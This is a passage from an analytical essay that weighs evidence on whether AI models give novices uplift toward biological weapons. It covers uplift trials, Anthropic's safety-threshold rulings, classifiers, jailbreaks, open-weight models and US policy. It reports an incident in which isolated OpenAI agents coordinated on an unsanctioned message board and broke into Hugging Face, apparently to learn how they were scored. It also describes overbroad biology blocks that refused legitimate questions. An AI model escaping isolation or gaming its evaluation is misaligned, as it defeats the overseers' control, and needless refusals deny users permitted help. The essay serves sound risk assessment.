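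Anthropic's planning trials used human participants. *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that in early 2025, novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than those without a model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a later trial with Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Opus 4 got "much higher scores" and made far fewer critical errors.

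The groups had only eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic was also testing its own product, though the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan leaves out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the company's finding that its new models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

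Anthropic presented the trial as an update to RAND's result and credited the change to better models, which is probably part of the explanation. But RAND's teams had struggled with models that refused to help, while Anthropic's used one that would not refuse. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of fewer refusals.

### Novices against experts, on screen

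A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on hard problems from eight sets, all done on a computer ("in silico"), and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could switch among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

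Novices with AI were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without, making them roughly 3.4 times as accurate. This is a large effect, though the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. The headline result gave the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

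Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so these scores do not show that the novices were as capable as virologists. The written and multiple-choice results also come from a group of ten people, who took turns working with and without AI.

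Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%, so the novices were apparently rejecting good answers or failing to get them from the models. But on one broad test of difficult questions, the novices with AI beat every model.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because participants no longer had to find the right literature. If so, this gives some support to the "already online" objection, since part of AI's benefit is helping people find published work faster. But that help may be decisive for a novice who would otherwise never have found or understood the paper.

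### In the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had supposed. The pilot had too few participants and its tasks were too easy to support a firmer conclusion.

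The best evidence comes from a trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The researchers published their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

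The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. This is close to the danger Amodei describes in his essay, in which a model guides an ordinary person through a process that takes weeks or months, the way technical support might.

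Three of the tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would do so. They overestimated both groups, but the one with AI by much more.

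The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed the step in 21 cases. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, although it uses far more of the data.

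The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body, and the biosecurity charity Sentinel Bio. Anthropic had announced in 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum, apparently this one. The results did not prove the companies' warnings.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, but it fits the details of the trial only partly. It is hard to describe in writing how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, the task expected to depend most on tacit knowledge, and AI helped most clearly with that task. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often proposed the wrong sequences and materials, which are mistakes of knowledge made before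 any lab work began.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge has always been overrated as a barrier. They point to an extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry, and to models from 2024 that gave accurate guidance for a demanding virological procedure. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to a weapon. However, they judged the instructions without having novices follow them, and participants in the Active Site trial found such instructions very hard to follow. Their argument gives better reason not to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier than to believe that the barrier has gone.

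Poor use of the models probably accounts for more of the gap. Novices have to work out what to ask, whereas benchmarks use well-formed questions written by experts. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and their confidence that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Heavy users of the models were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

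The trial was also too small for a task this difficult. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but few participants finished. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a moderate effect.

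Zhang and colleagues used much the same models, so the models' age explains none of the difference. It does affect how far either study applies to the models of 2026.

### "Perhaps doubling or tripling"

In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He did not identify the measurements, but he said they had led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, so the most likely source is the planning trial. If so, "likelihood of success" is the wrong phrase, because doubling a plan's score does not double its chance of working. A single serious error can make an otherwise good plan fail.

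The two large trials allow a rough check. In the table, the on-screen figure of 3.4 comes from the reported accuracies. Its interval is converted from the odds ratio's interval, assuming a 5% rate without AI.

| What the study measured | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on screen (Zhang and colleagues) | about 3.4 | about 2.4 to 5.3 |
| Core laboratory tasks, as observed (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
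| Core laboratory tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Typical laboratory task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Core laboratory tasks, as forecast | 2.25 | – |

Amodei's range is about right for work on a computer, and perhaps a little low. For laboratory work, a doubling is possible but higher than the best estimate, and a tripling is unlikely. He wrote a few weeks before either trial appeared, and the forecasters who expected a ratio of 2.25 made a similar guess.

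The trial showed no sign of small gains multiplying from step to step, though such compounding over a long process could help defend his figure. Three steps at 1.42 each would multiply to nearly 2.9, but the combined model put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.32. A real attempt would involve more steps, including several that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Nobody has measured whether AI helps with those.

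### Models released since

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still cites the Active Site result when it calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

The uplift from newer models is probably larger. Better models make fewer errors such as wrong sequences and unsuitable materials, and the same review reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors. An agent that plans the work and checks the novice's choices would also depend less on the novice asking good questions.

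Any estimate of how much larger is a guess. Before the trial, Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it on the Virology Capabilities Test within a year, yet people in the laboratory still got only a modest benefit. The trial ended in August 2025, about a month into the forecast window, so there is no public laboratory measurement for the remaining eleven months.

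## Evidence from released models: safety rulings, recorded misuse and the policy response

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to judge with each major release whether the model could help people make weapons. These rulings cover the whole forecast period, including the eleven months without a public laboratory trial. Because Anthropic also made the forecast, the reasoning behind the rulings matters more than the rulings themselves.

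### "No longer confidently rule out"

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. It had trained earlier models to refuse dangerous requests and protected them against opportunistic theft. It designed ASL-3 to withstand skilled attackers who lack government backing.

Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. That September, it explained that because of better test results, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

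That is much weaker than saying that the model could help them, which would need evidence that somebody did better with it. The weaker statement partly reflects the limits of the tests. Once a model scores near the top of every test that used to provide reassurance, its developer can't rule out much, whether or not the model would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of meaningful help at 10% or 90%. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to apply the stricter safeguards unless it has shown that a model is well below the threshold.

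In the same September post, Anthropic placed AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly" among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. This is compatible with Amodei's 2023 "50-50" estimate only if he meant the chance that models would gain the ability to assist such attacks, not the chance of an attack.

### Two thresholds, and the first model to reach one

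Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers novel weapons. CB-1 matches the testimony more closely because Amodei was worried about people who lack expertise.

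Anthropic has never said which model first had CB-1 ability. The earliest candidate is Opus 4, because the company's doubt about that model amounted to a doubt about CB-1, although the label did not yet exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, was the first under the new rules. In it, the company reported applying the CB-1 safeguards but found it "hard to be confident" that a model passes the threshold. In June, the company treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 ability, "as with many previous models".

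The firmest wording came on 1 September, five weeks after the forecast window closed. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 ability and could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. Anthropic was less certain further into the same document, where it wrote that this was difficult to say with full confidence, that it had treated earlier models as CB-1 "conservatively", and that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold. Read alone, the summary can make the forecast seem more clearly fulfilled than the full document does.

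### Trials with biologists instead of novices

The trials behind the 2026 rulings mostly used people with doctorates. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

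The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The gap of 2.3 between the two models is imprecise, because the groups were small and people using the even older Opus 4.5 in an earlier round averaged 5.6, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 users did, however, have four days to fit in their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

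Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to call the result notable if the average fell below 1.8. A drop in the average from 6.6 failures to 4.3 helps only someone who can find and fix the remaining failures, and that person is closer to being an expert than the people Amodei described to the Senate. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists seem to have added little.

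In a second trial, ten biologists with access to the model wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help, and they thought the results were much like those for earlier models.

### Mythos 5 and "well-resourced" actors

Anthropic's strongest statement inside the window came on 9 June 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

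The strongest single piece of evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included an expert in plant disease, but two of the other three beat all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, there were only six pairs, all of them had the model, and nobody tested the plans on a plant. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the plant disease experts did marginally better, although the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose.

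Amodei warned in 2023 that AI would widen the range of people capable of an attack. A well-funded team of experts is already capable of one, or close to it. The June finding is therefore only a loose test of his testimony, though it is more alarming in one respect, because it concerns novel weapons.

Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but admitted that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The ruling also depended on a definition that had changed since April. Under the April definition, a model had CB-2 ability if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By June, the model had to be able to replace the handful of world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances would arguably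 have met the April definition, at least for the most destructive weapons.

Anthropic had already warned in April that a literal reading would cover many existing models and that it would probably revise the text, so the change was not devised late to clear Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new definition among the changes to its policy. Still, a company that can change the definition between two releases has a lot of freedom in deciding which models meet it.

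In later rulings, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 ability. It listed weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In November it ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

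| Model | Months after testimony | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 22 | Anthropic could not rule out meaningful help | No need for still stricter safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 32 | "Hard to be confident"; CB-1 safeguards applied | Below CB-2 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 34 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, but near the border |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 37 | CB-1 in the summary, "may cross" in the body | Below CB-2 |
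| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 39 | Biology safeguards kept on the public version | Below CB-2 |

### Who checks the rulings

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 also thought it unlikely that the model had reached CB-2, but they criticized Anthropic for relying heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of those experts assessed chemical weapons. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero for usefulness. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources. METR independently assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, but Anthropic reported no equivalent outside assessment of the biological risk.

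It is unclear which way self-interest would bias the company's rulings, because finding a model dangerous supports Amodei's forecast and makes the product look powerful, while finding it safe lets the company sell it with fewer restrictions.

The thresholds are themselves biased towards a finding of "not crossed". No ethical experiment can show a model guiding someone all the way to a working weapon, so a developer can always point to an untested step. Anthropic has partly made up for this by adding safeguards before conceding that a model needs them, as it did with Opus 4 and Mythos 5.

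### What safeguards do to the test

Amodei's written forecast applied only if safeguards were weak. The trials mostly used versions of the models with the safeguards removed, so they are a better test of the forecast than Claude's public behaviour.

The main safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that checks what the user types and what Claude writes, and intervenes when it detects help with weapons. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They are meant only to stop anyone from getting a long chain of assistance, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic's main worry is a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly any dangerous question. It expects people to keep finding new jailbreaks, and uses them to train better classifiers.

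Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He worried that companies without them would gain an advantage, since no company is required to keep them.

Safeguards have also hindered biologists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it added broad classifiers that diverted biology questions to an older model or blocked them. The company acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. So for two months, most of the biology questions that Fable 5 turned away were apparently ones that Anthropic later thought it could safely answer.

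Classifiers cannot prevent misuse once someone has stolen the model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, but it does not believe such states are prioritizing this.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap because anyone can download them, run them without a classifier and retrain them to stop refusing. The best ones trail the leading closed models by months. By July 2026 people could probably download a model about as capable overall as Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unwilling to release without ASL-3 fourteen months earlier. For open-weight models, the condition in Amodei's forecast held. A laboratory trial of novices using them would be better evidence about the forecast than another ruling on Claude.

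### Has anyone been harmed?

There is no publicly known biological attack in which AI helped the attacker. This is only weak evidence against the forecast when it is read as predicting an attack. RAND counted 36 biological terrorist attacks in 50 years, which is about 0.7 a year, or about one since the forecast window opened. Even if AI had doubled that rate from the first day, it would have added only about one expected attack, and the chance of seeing no extra attack would still be about 37%.

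Amodei thinks skill and motive rarely coincide because someone with a virologist's skills usually has a career and a good deal to lose, whereas people who want to kill at random tend to lack the training or discipline. There are exceptions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, cites the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and came from a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

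Amodei wrote that he would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become easy. He thinks the danger builds over several years as millions of people gain access. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast even harder to refute, since he has not said how many years without an attack should change his mind.

If the will to attack were equally rare among everyone, raising the number of capable people from tens of thousands to tens of millions would multiply the potential attackers by a thousand, provided that skill was all they lacked. Sceptics overlook this increase when they argue that spreading the skill will change little because the will to attack is scarce. The laboratory trials give little reason to think that models have yet spread the skill on anything like this scale.

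By contrast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks, a risk Amodei also named in 2023, by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's 24 November 2026 article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen.

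A hacker needs no laboratory, learns within seconds whether a step has worked, and can make money from an attack. Would-be biological attackers can use the same open models. This suggests that materials, practical difficulty and motive explain more of the scarcity of recorded biological misuse than the safeguards on closed models do.

Amodei had expected truly autonomous systems slightly later, in more than two to three years but perhaps not much more. In July 2026, three years after the hearing, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn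 how the evaluation scored them. The agents went well beyond following instructions, though they were far from being systems with lasting goals of their own. The incident makes Amodei's timing look reasonable or even a little late.

### What Congress did

By December 2026 no federal law required the tests that Amodei had asked for in 2023. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the 2023 request because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would begin nearly five years after the hearing.

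Amodei had meanwhile become more cautious about regulation. In his January 2026 essay he proposed starting with transparency rules, which require companies to disclose their tests and safety practices, and adding stricter rules as evidence of particular dangers became clearer. He thought the time for targeted rules on biological weapons might be near, and by June Anthropic was again asking for mandatory independent testing. Oddly, he had asked for mandatory testing in 2023, when the evidence was thin, but wanted to start with the weaker transparency rules in 2026, when there was more of it. Perhaps he had learned how hard it is to design a test worth making mandatory.

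In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress about biological weapons. They asked for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records, which some sellers already do voluntarily. They did not ask for tests of AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several sellers also signed, and that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a screening bill in February. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Less than two months of the forecast window remained, and the letter still described this erosion as a future possibility.

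### Acting before the evidence is in

Screening DNA orders is the easiest case for acting early. Waiting for evidence that would convince everybody means waiting for a successful attack. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the cost of the disaster multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and that screening costs $1 billion a year. Screening then pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic by at least 0.01 percentage points. It would also work against attackers who don't use chatbots, so people can support it without settling whether Amodei was right about 2026.

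DNA sellers' screening has limits. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that get past it and still assemble as intended. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that the test is a good indicator of whether the designs would work.

The arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough, and nobody can measure how much a given rule reduces the risk. Early rules can also lock in bad tests. A law written in 2023 might well have required multiple-choice biology exams, which models soon mastered and which turned out to be a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory. The blocks on Fable 5 show how much legitimate science a hurried safeguard can obstruct. Anthropic could loosen those blocks within two months, but if they had been set by statute, Congress would have had to amend it.

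These are good objections to broad, permanent limits on what models may discuss, but they are much weaker against independent testing with published results. Such testing would cost comparatively little and would supply the evidence that both Amodei and his critics have lacked.
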